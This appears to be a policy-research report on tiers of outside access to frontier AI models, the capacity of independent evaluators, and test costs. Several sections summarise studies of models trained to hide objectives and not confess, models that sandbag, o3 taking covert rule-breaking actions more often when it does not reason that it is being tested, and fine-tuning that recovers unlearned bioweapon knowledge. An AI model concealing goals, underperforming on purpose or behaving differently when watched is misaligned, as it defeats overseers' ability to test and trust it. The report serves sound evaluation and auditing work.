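# Staged access to frontier AI models and the growth of independent testing capacity

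## What levels of access are there, and what counts as testing capacity?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities are at or near the best of any such model at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and keep most of them closed, which means outsiders can use them over the internet but cannot download them. Before releasing a model, the company tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

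An external evaluator is a person or body outside an AI company that tests the company's models independently or examines its safety practices. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) names several. Apollo Research looks for scheming, a model's covert pursuit of goals that its developer did not intend. METR measures how much substantial work a model can do by itself, Irregular focuses on cybersecurity, and AVERI works on auditing. The main government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

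A closed model's developer largely decides how much access outside testers get. Staged access means expanding that access in steps, each with its own conditions. It differs from staged release, in which a company gradually makes a model available to the public, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. Whether wider access also makes outside testers more capable in their own right is a separate and disputed question.

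### What there is to get access to

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, its weights, and an architecture, the fixed plan of calculations that combines those numbers with an input. Text enters as tokens, which are often shorter than words: Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, give the example of "computation", which a model might read as "com", "put" and "ation". As the tokens pass through the network, each layer produces intermediate numbers, the activations. At the far end comes a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, the logit, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities:

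p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which sets how random the output is. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the token with the highest logit. Software draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

Training sets the values of the weights. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from what the trainer wants, and the gradient measures how the loss would change if any one weight moved a little. Training repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it, among other things, to make a model refuse harmful requests. A helpful-only model is a version without this refusal training. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at some point during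 training.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Companies often hide it from ordinary users or show only a summary. Commercial products usually also have classifiers, separate filters that block some prompts and some answers. Customers' programs reach the model and its classifiers through an API (application programming interface), which accepts a prompt and returns the output while the model stays on the company's servers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the API. They can also train the refusals away, which is a large part of why companies guard the weights closely.

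### From a customer's account to the weights

An evaluator with only an ordinary account can write a script to send thousands of prompts, then store and score the answers. But it can start only after the release, when any harm may already be under way, and it has to work through the product's filters, so a refusal may conceal an ability. Limits on the number of queries can leave too few answers for sound statistics. Brundage and colleagues add that the company may update the model partway through a large test or, under heavy load, swap in a weaker one without notice, and that a bug may appear only after hours of running.

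*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts everything above this into three depths. With black-box access before release, the evaluator still only sends inputs and reads outputs, but on better terms than a customer gets. The developer may provide several checkpoints to compare, show the raw chain of thought, or let the evaluator switch off the classifiers. It may also offer a helpful-only model, which makes it easier to tell whether the model refuses a task or is unable to do it.

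Grey-box access gives the evaluator partial access to the model. The evaluator can upload a file of its own examples, have the company's servers fine-tune the model on them, and query the altered model without seeing the weights. It can change how the software picks tokens and see how the classifiers responded to a prompt. It may also be able to see some activations. It can read log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its output tokens, which saves a lot of work. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a one-word question 3% of the time. A black-box evaluator who asks a thousand times will get an estimate with a standard error of about half a percentage point, while a grey-box evaluator can get the figure directly from the log-probability.

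White-box access also lets the evaluator record every activation and gradient, change activations in the middle of a calculation and observe how the output changes, fine-tune with its own loss function, and test the classifiers separately from the model. The evaluator does not need a copy of the weights for this. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can indirectly run any process on the model but cannot copy the weights.

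At the far end of the range, the evaluator holds the weights on its own machines. Queries no longer pass through the developer, so the developer cannot watch the tests, change the model partway through or close the account. But the evaluator has to find the computing power, keep the model running and protect the weights from theft. Anyone can have this level of access to an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. For closed models, Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no external evaluator had yet piloted even white-box access. The first embedded evaluations, in which outside staff work inside a developer, came later that year.

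### Where the levels came from

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave that name to controlled, arm's-length use of a model through cloud services, as an alternative to distributing the software itself. Shevlane was concerned about misuse and argued that developers should restrict what users can do with a system and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. However, auditors often want to modify or reverse-engineer the systems they test.

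In 2023, Bucknall and Trager reviewed published safety papers and interviewed AI researchers to find the least access outsiders would need to do useful research. They sorted access into five groups: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and background material such as training data. The access needed depended heavily on the field. Most evaluations at the time looked only at behaviour and needed little beyond sampling, preferably after some fine-tuning. Interpretability research, which studies how a network arrives at its outputs, often required both inspecting and modifying the internals. They proposed a "research API" that would give sufficiently trusted researchers logits, fine-tuning, stable model versions and families of related models that differ in, say, size.

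A year later, Casper and colleagues borrowed the terms black-, grey- and white-box access from software testing and added "outside-the-box" access for material such as documentation, source code and training data. They took a harder line against relying on black-box audits, arguing that nobody can test every possible input to a language model, so the result depends on which prompts the auditor thought of. An auditor who sees only outputs also cannot study the filters separately from the model. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

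The level of access an auditor needs depends on the purpose of the audit, even for a single model. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a statement from a US government agency, gives two examples. Someone checking whether a system produces unlawful discrimination may need only its inputs and outputs. One commenter told the agency that auditors assessing the damage a thief could do with stolen weights need to be able to simulate the thief's access.

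### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues' main addition was to separate access to the model, information about it, and time, which earlier schemes had partly combined. Information covers the training data, the company's deployment set-up, its own test results, and its safeguards. Time can be the tightest limit. For example, external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

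A shortage of one can sometimes cancel the benefit of another. A team with three days will not get through a long file on training methods, and deeper access to the model usually takes longer to use. Deeper access can also partly make up for a lack of time, since log-probabilities let a hurried team reach a firm result with fewer samples. But Charnock and colleagues do not think that model access, information and time can replace one another. They give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour, which may be very hard to find from outputs alone, even for an evaluator who has the full dataset.

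They combined these parts into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes the ones below it. In the table, dual-use topics are those with both harmless and harmful applications, a system prompt is the standing instruction that a developer places before the user's text, and scaffolding is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

| | AL1: black-box, minimal information | AL2: grey-box, substantial information | AL3: white-box, comprehensive information |
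|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries through an API; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; classifiers on or off | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, choice of sampling algorithm, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Adds full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, full access to classifiers |
| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; dual-use topics included; the document setting out intended behaviour; domains covered in fine-tuning and safety training | Same as AL1 | Adds a detailed breakdown of the datasets and of how the company selected and filtered them |
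| Deployment | System prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Adds configurations for tools and data connections, and sampling settings | Adds the architecture of the scaffolding |
| Company's own tests | Statements about internal results, including conflicting ones | Adds a detailed description of methods | Adds full reports and transcripts, and analyses of how well safeguards work |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards; design and measured performance of filters | Same as AL1 | Adds filter thresholds, safety datasets and rules for employees' access |
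| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates; models of low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step-changes in capability; releases that hang on the result |

Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but it was well above what many evaluators had in practice. Its twenty business days are about four times what the testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got, and Brundage and colleagues wrote in the same month that evaluators rarely if ever saw chains of thought.

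The labels are also approximate. "Minimal information" at AL1 includes the filters' design and performance, which Charnock and colleagues elsewhere class as substantial information. They include these details because the Code expects evaluators to judge whether safeguards work. Their list of methods counts access to some activations as grey-box, yet AL2 includes none. They based the levels on public accounts of company practice and expect to revise them, and they note that a company may give AL3 access on one row and AL1 on another. I would therefore treat "AL2" as shorthand for a bundle and check the individual rows before drawing conclusions.

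Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels with similar-looking labels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, but these grade how confident a sceptical outsider can be in an audit's conclusions rather than the level of access. Access is one factor, along with interviews, company records and continuous monitoring, and white-box access to the models begins only at AAL-3.

### The same words for different things

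There is little agreement on what counts as black-, grey- or white-box access, as fine-tuning shows. Casper and colleagues allow fine-tuning only with white-box access, or with de facto white-box access, which doesn't include a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues class training on one's own data as grey-box and training with one's own loss function as white-box. Brundage and colleagues' table of access levels lists custom fine-tuning as "outside-the-box" access, along with source code and training data. The table also puts helpful-only models in that category, whereas Charnock and colleagues class them as black-box.

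The classification of the chain of thought has varied just as much. Charnock and colleagues treat it as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues define it as grey-box but include it with black-box API access in their lowest assurance level. Hurel and colleagues, who wrote for the British defence institute RUSI with Google's support, adopted the names AL1 to AL3 but moved the raw chain of thought and the system prompt up to AL2. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper about investigating incidents, defines grey-box access as having the logs, prompts and tool records of a deployed system. The party with this access is typically a business that runs another company's model, and it might never see log-probabilities.

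If a team spends three weeks prompting a helpful-only model and reading its chain of thought, Charnock and colleagues would call that black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues' table classifies it as grey-box plus outside-the-box. Both descriptions are accurate, but readers who saw only one label could form quite different ideas of how thorough the testing was, depending on which label they saw. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing the access and methods behind it. A list of the actual permissions helps readers do this much more than a label such as "grey-box".

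Charnock and colleagues' scheme is the most useful of these for asking how access might build skill, because it sorts permissions mainly by what the evaluator does. From here on, this report uses black-box, grey-box and white-box as they define them. An evaluator given a helpful-only model is working with a different model but still prompts it and reads its outputs, so the scheme counts this as the shallowest kind of access. Depth is a poor guide to danger, however, because a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

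### Testing capacity

Testing capacity is what an evaluator can do with its own resources, as distinct from the access a developer grants, and it has six parts. The evaluator needs staff who can design tests and interpret the results, including specialists in fields such as virology or network security. It needs methods, which include good test tasks and skill at elicitation, meaning getting a model to show its full ability. It needs software to run the model through those tasks and score it and, with deeper access, to train it or read its activations. It also needs compute, meaning processors and time on them; security good enough to protect secrets, from login credentials to dangerous findings; and funding that continues when one contract ends.

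The word "own" is the most important in that definition. Casper and colleagues' diagram of outside-the-box access includes computing resources and technical support. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should receive enough tools and compute from some source, having found that outside assessors generally work with a fraction of what developers have. Such help can make a test much better, but if the developer supplies it, the evaluator loses it along with the account and may have no more capacity than before. A fair check is to ask what the team could still do if the developer cut it off. The title of *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) similarly lists data and compute separately from access.

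The type of access also determines whether a team has to learn to run the training itself, even if the experiment is the same. To fine-tune a model through an API, a team needs a good dataset, a modest program and a budget for fees. To fine-tune downloaded weights, it needs suitable processors and engineers who can run a training job, and for a closed model it needs a way to keep the weights from leaking.

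One expectation is that people get good at testing frontier models by testing them, so a developer that opens a level of access should find more outsiders able to work at that level a year or two later. Bucknall and Trager's interviews give this some support. Access weighed heavily in researchers' choice of projects, and some had dropped work on behaviour that appears only in the most capable models. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, goes further and treats equal access for insiders and outsiders as a top priority, because outsiders could then direct billions of dollars' worth of AI labour towards making things go well. I find the interviews suggestive but limited, because they show that researchers do different work when they lack access, not that they build teams and tools when they get it. Researchers can also practise white-box methods on open-weight models without anyone's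 permission, though not on the strongest closed ones.

The opposite expectation is that access makes evaluators dependent on developers. An evaluator with a convenient interface doesn't have to build its own tools, and any it does build may work only with one company's system and stop working when that system changes. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators need good relations with a developer to see its next model, which may put subtle pressure on them to avoid findings that would spoil those relations. On this view, a team could test every major release for years and get better at using the access it receives, but still be unable to run a serious test by itself.

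Both explanations predict more outside testing as access widens, so a count of published evaluations cannot distinguish between them. Better evidence would be whether a team can apply its methods to another developer's model, or repeat a test on its own machines. Even then, access might not be the cause, because a grant, a legal duty to commission outside tests or a paying customer could have produced the same team.

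## What can an evaluator find at each level that it would miss below it?

Deeper access can help outside evaluators find faults that they would be unlikely to notice in a model's outputs. They don't need it for faults they can measure well from outputs alone.

### What a clean test proves

In the simplest black-box test, an evaluator sends a model n prompts, checks each answer for some failure, such as usable instructions for making a toxin, and finds none. Suppose the model fails on a share p of prompts like these. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible, the 95% upper bound:

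(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small p this gives p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, an evaluator who sees no failures in n runs can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. After 300 clean runs, that bound is about 1%. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, and the evaluator pays for the tokens in all of them. A popular model that fails on 1 in 10,000 prompts of the kind tested, and answers a million of them a day, fails about 100 times a day, yet a 300-run test would miss the problem about 97% of the time.

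The calculation assumes independent trials, and 30,000 small variations on one prompt are closer to a single trial than to 30,000. It also assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones the model will meet in use. An attacker breaks that assumption by searching for a prompt that works. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. An evaluator can't try them all, so the worst behaviour found by prompting is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. The result also applies only to the checkpoint tested, which may differ from the one the company releases.

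### Reading a rare answer off the probabilities

Log-probabilities can spare the evaluator this sampling for a fixed answer of several tokens, just as they can for a one-word "yes". The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

P(y | x) = P(y_1 | x) · P(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · P(y_k | x, y_1, …, y_{k−1})

Suppose the worrying output is a four-token command that deletes a backup. The evaluator feeds the model the prompt followed by the command and reads off the probability of each token: 0.02, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. Their product is 1 in 10,000. A single pass through the model gives this rate directly, whereas 30,000 samples would produce about three examples of the command and a rough estimate.

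The shortcut works only if the interface reports the probability of any token the evaluator chooses, however unlikely. A list of the few most likely tokens is not enough. The output being tested must also have a fixed wording, because harmful advice can be phrased in countless ways and nobody can add up the probabilities of them all.

When a model writes a chain of thought, the probability of its final answer depends on the reasoning before it, so the evaluator has to sample the reasoning many times and average the answer's probability over those samples. This still works better than counting answers, unless the failure follows only from a rare line of reasoning. The evaluator then has to keep sampling until that reasoning appears.

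### Knowledge that prompting does not reach

When a model gives a wrong answer about a dangerous subject, it may lack the knowledge, or its training may have suppressed it. An evaluator often can't tell which from prompts alone, but can by fine-tuning the model, because a little extra training tends to bring back suppressed knowledge and is far too little to teach a subject from nothing.

Che and colleagues tested how large the difference is on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They tried to remove biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, using eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove one body of knowledge and leave the rest intact. They tested eight checkpoints from each method and one model published by other researchers, for a total of 65 models. They attacked each model in eleven ways, five that searched for prompts and six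 that tampered with the model itself by fine-tuning it, pruning its weights or disturbing its activations.

A black-box evaluator would have missed knowledge that could still be recovered after the unlearning method that best combined forgetting with general ability. Before unlearning, the model correctly answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions on dual-use biology. Afterwards its score was 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompting attack raised the score to 28%, so an evaluator who could only use prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%.

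On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompting attack. The UK's AI Security Institute also supplied a prompting attack that it kept secret from the researchers who built the defences, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, and a single step recovered over 25 percentage points for six of the eight defence methods. The one method that held up against fine-tuning had damaged the model so badly that it struggled to write fluently.

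The result of 64 out of 65 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the models descend from the same 8-billion-parameter parent and most are snapshots of the same few training runs. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide broader support in *TamperBench*. They ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models, adjusting each attack's settings to each model, and found that current defences largely fail. For closed models, Che and colleagues cite other researchers who broke GPT-3.5's safety training by fine-tuning it on as few as 10 examples.

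Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, which requires only grey-box access, was more effective here than the white-box attacks on activations. For this question, then, the evaluator gets most of the benefit without seeing the model's internals.

An attacker who stole the weights, or downloaded them after the company published them, would get a result close to the 66%. If the model stays behind an API that doesn't allow fine-tuning, the 66% is a cautious overestimate and only loosely predicts what a clever prompter could achieve. Che and colleagues used the results of other attacks to predict each model's worst result under prompting, and including tampering attacks raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

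### What access is worth next to data and compute

Access to activations and gradients lets evaluators use many more methods. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, list the access that each technique needs. Prompt-based red-teaming needs only outputs. Some methods of finding backdoors need gradients. Steering, which adds a vector to the activations to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction, requires changing the model's computation while it runs. They compare black-box testing to biology without a microscope. The list shows which methods an evaluator could run with more access, but not how much more it would find.

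Goyal, Cen and Ho set out to measure that in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published in November 2026. They treated access as one of three resources, the other two being data and compute, and worked out how far each can stand in for the others. Their procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose an audit task and the property to measure.
2. Choose a score for how accurate the auditor is.
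3. Build a probe, here a small neural network that turns whatever the auditor can see into an estimate of the property.
4. List the resources and the amounts of each to try.
5. Train and score a probe at every combination of amounts.
6. Repeat with other probe designs and keep the best score for each combination.
7. Draw curves through the combinations that score equally well.

The curves show how far extra queries can make up for shallower access. If one curve passes through both "deep access, few queries" and "shallow access, many queries", an auditor who is refused the first can ask for the second. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, more access does not improve the audit. Only a researcher who already has full access and knows the right answers can carry out the procedure, so it is a tool for planning audits. Each score is a lower limit on what an auditor with those resources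 could do, because someone may design a better probe.

Goyal, Cen and Ho applied it to three tasks. In each, they started with access to the model's output, then added its logit or log-probabilities, and then its hidden layers, beginning with the one nearest the output. They measured data by the number of queries and compute by the size of the probe.

**Fairness.** The auditor had to estimate how far a classifier's average prediction differed between two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with a wide range of gaps. Giving the auditor more access cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a gap that can run from 0 to 1. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and going from 4 queries to 100 cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the auditor can estimate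 it from the outputs alone if it collects enough of them.

**Manipulated answers.** In this test, the auditor must detect when a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different one. The score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.50.

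With the predictions alone, detection stayed at 0.50 no matter how much data or compute the auditor had. The logit added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Added to the 0.50 baseline, these gains give roughly 0.69, which is well above chance but far from a reliable test.

The auditor also needed less access when the developer cheated less carefully. In the main experiment, the developer chose a substitute query on which the model was about as confident as on the real one. When the researchers dropped this precaution, the substitutes fell near the classifier's decision boundary, where its confidence is low, and the auditor could detect nearly all of them from the logit alone.

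**Lies.** The third task used four open-weight language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (sizes in billions of parameters). Each had answered questions about whether simple statements were true, sometimes after being told to be truthful and sometimes after being told to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the text of the instruction. The table gives the AUROC for the largest probe, averaged over 64 runs.

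| Model | 3,000 transcripts, reply text only | 3,000 transcripts, text and log-probabilities | 100 transcripts, adding one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, adding one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

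On average, an auditor with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored higher (0.92) than one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.90). The 0.90 already includes log-probabilities, so it describes a grey-box auditor rather than one who sees only text. The lead comes mostly from Qwen. The two options were level for Gemma, and the 3,000 transcripts gave the higher score for Mistral.

Once the probe had one hidden layer, each additional layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 at any level. Asking a developer for activations from one layer would have been nearly as good as asking for activations from every layer.

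### When the lie is of a new kind

The probes score much lower on kinds of lies they were not trained on. Goyal, Cen and Ho tested the trained probes in three other settings. In one, a user states a harmful purpose and asks whether the model knows the answer to a question, and the model denies knowing it. In another, the model picks a wrong option when answering the same sort of user. In the third, the model misdescribes its own character. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on the new ones.

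More access did not always improve detection. On the wrong-option lies, the Llama probe scored 0.57 with log-probabilities but 0.49, no better than guessing, when it also had the hidden layers. Whenever the probe used hidden layers, more training data also made its results slightly worse on average. The researchers think the likely explanation is overfitting, because hidden states contain so much detail that a probe can learn features of one type of lie. The probe may also have been detecting traces of being told to deceive rather than the lies themselves, since the researchers replayed every transcript with its instruction in place.

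The extra access still helped on unfamiliar lies. The paper reports scores for both reply text alone and full access in eight pairings of a model with a new setting, and full access did better in all eight. It averaged about 0.68, compared with about 0.54 for text alone. An auditor with only the text was close to guessing, while one with access to every layer ranked a lie above an honest reply about two times in three.

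These numbers may not apply directly to frontier models. The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and three small hidden layers. The language models were open-weight systems of 24 to 72 billion parameters, and their lies came from a benchmark. The paper's contour charts also plot the best of 64 runs on the test data, which inflates the results for every combination, although the lie-detection tables give averages.

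The experiment could understate the value of white-box access because it leaves out much of what that access is for. The probes could not choose follow-up questions based on earlier answers, fine-tune the model or steer it. The experiment could also overstate that value because the probes were trained on labelled examples of lies, which an auditor may not have for a new frontier model.

### Looking for a hidden objective

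Often an evaluator does not know what it is looking for. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one group trains a fault into a model and others try to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how training rewarded it, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho note that the team that missed it had only API access, while the successful teams had the weights and the training data.

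The game is probably the best-known evidence for deep access, but that evidence is limited. Four teams examined one model, and the teams differed in membership as well as access. The results also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data, which counts as information rather than model access. A company could provide a searchable copy of its fine-tuning data without giving access to the model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another game from 2025, run by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

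Their own, much larger experiment had the opposite result. They built 56 versions of Llama 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. They trained the models not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then investigated each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

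With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were all black-box. One of them raised success to 58.0% by having a second AI model write varied openings and giving the model raw text to continue, without the formatting that marks a conversation. Tools that read or changed activations did worse than this one on every type of model. They helped on the easiest targets, where the average rose from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered success by between three and four percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confession. Steering the model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, because steered models admitted to faults they did not have and the agent pursued those admissions.

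Individual cases show why the averages differ. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. Using ordinary chat, the agent uncovered this in 1 run out of 16. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can interpret, revealed features about regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to the right answer in 8 runs. But with two of the black-box tools, it found the answer in 15. No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. The agent succeeded there by having the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how it treated people from different companies.

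Evaluators still need more than an ordinary chat window to use these black-box tools. They must be able to remove the chat formatting or write the opening words of the model's reply, and a developer can allow or block either.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that access to a tool did not guarantee any benefit from it. The agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was offered without the second model's help. The output of the white-box tools was too long and noisy to use until the researchers had built several stages of filtering. An outside team that receives activations for the first time is likely to have the same problem and to need its own engineers to solve it.

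The comparison is not quite fair to white-box methods, because the investigator was a small model, human experts might have got more from the same activations, and nobody had the training data that successful auditors had in 2025. The main results all come from one base model. The researchers also added the behaviours by narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that emerges gradually over a long training run. On the hardest group of models, however, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, so more access of the kind tested would not have made those audits succeed.

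### Models that recognise a test

A test is informative only if the model behaves in it roughly as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines this. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, 30,000 runs without a failure show only that failures are rare in tests it can recognise, and the rate in ordinary use could be far higher.

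Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy post written with AVERI and published in May, bases its argument on this problem. Apollo wants evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness is always present and always affects the results of black-box tests. To address this, it proposes giving them access to raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and intermediate activations. Where a developer steers its own model to suppress awareness during testing, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent control. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it earns its income by testing models for deception, but it offers evidence that others can examine.

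Apollo, working with OpenAI, measured how often the reasoning model o3 took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Removing the passages in which the model reasoned that it might be in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour, because the experimenters altered the reasoning directly.

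Other evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned being in a test in 0.8% of cases. Using probes on the activations and a tool that puts activations into words, Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5%. If that is right, an evaluator who reads only the chain of thought will miss most of this awareness. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to it in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat.

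The experiments that Apollo presents as one case for white-box access need different permissions. The o3 experiment required reading and editing the raw chain of thought, which a developer could allow without giving access to model internals such as activations or gradients. Only the work on unspoken awareness and steering needs white-box access, and the evidence from that work is weaker.

Goyal, Cen and Ho found part of the same weakness in lie detection. Anthropic derived its probes from contrasting sets of prompts, much as the lie detectors learned from contrasting instructions. A probe that separates its own examples almost perfectly may do much worse on a new evaluation, where the model picks up different clues. Apollo argues that signals in activations are harder to suppress through training than outputs are. That may be true, but an evaluator also has to recognise the signal when its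 form changes, and the fall from 0.99 to 0.67 suggests that this is hard. The lie detectors could be checked against known answers, but evaluators have no such answers for unspoken awareness, so the true figure could be well above or below 6.5%.

Steering avoids part of this problem because the evaluator changes the representation and compares behaviour before and after, so it doesn't have to classify each transcript correctly. But it has to be sure that it has changed only the model's awareness of the test. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, so a steered model's behaviour can be misleading. A sensible control would be to push the activations equally hard in unrelated directions and check whether misbehaviour rises then too.

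The transfer results are therefore evidence against treating a white-box probe as a ready-made detector of evaluation awareness, but much weaker evidence against Apollo's demand that outsiders get the same access as the developer's own testers. However good or bad the probe behind the 6.5% figure is, an outside evaluator needs the model's activations to check that figure, which it could do by building a second probe from different examples.

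## What does a team need besides access, and what does it cost?

To build that second probe, a team would need someone who knows how to train one, a few thousand labelled transcripts, and machines to run the model on them. Permission to read activations doesn't include any of these. The main expense depends on the level of access: tokens and test software for an API, data and engineers for fine-tuning, and specialists and processors for work on a model's internals. Confidential material adds the cost of secure premises and vetted staff.

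### The price of one test through an API

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model can carry out cyberattacks by itself. It has 200 agent tasks, in which the model uses tools and works through a problem in steps. The team runs each task 8 times, because an agent may succeed on one try and fail on the next. Each run uses 1 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the cost is:

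one run = 1 × $4 + 0.05 × $20 = $5

whole test = 200 × 8 × $5 = $8,000

If the tasks are ten times as long and use ten times as many tokens, the test costs $80,000.

These prices are realistic. Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026) lists Anthropic's rates for Claude Opus 5.5 on 10 November 2026 as $4 and $20. The newest flagship models cost twice as much, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The table applies list prices from November 2026 to the same test.

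| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | 1,600 runs | Runs with ten times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $200 | $2,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 / $15 | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $8,000 | $80,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $16,000 | $160,000 |

A team can't rely on these figures for long. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, reports that OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% within five weeks of announcing it, which would have reduced the cost of this test from $2,080 to $416. Prices for top models have fallen more slowly. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* reports that the new Astra costs 20% less than the version OpenAI launched in September, so the test would now cost $16,000 instead of $20,000.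 Different models also split the same document into different numbers of tokens.

More precise results cost more. If the model succeeds about half the time, 1,600 runs give an average success rate with a standard error of about 1.25 percentage points, counting only random variation between runs. Halving that error takes four times as many runs, which would cost $32,000 at $5 each. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without a failure, which would cost $150,000. If each run were a single question with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, all 30,000 would cost about $420. Small teams can therefore afford thorough tests of what a model says much more easily than thorough tests of what it does over a long task.

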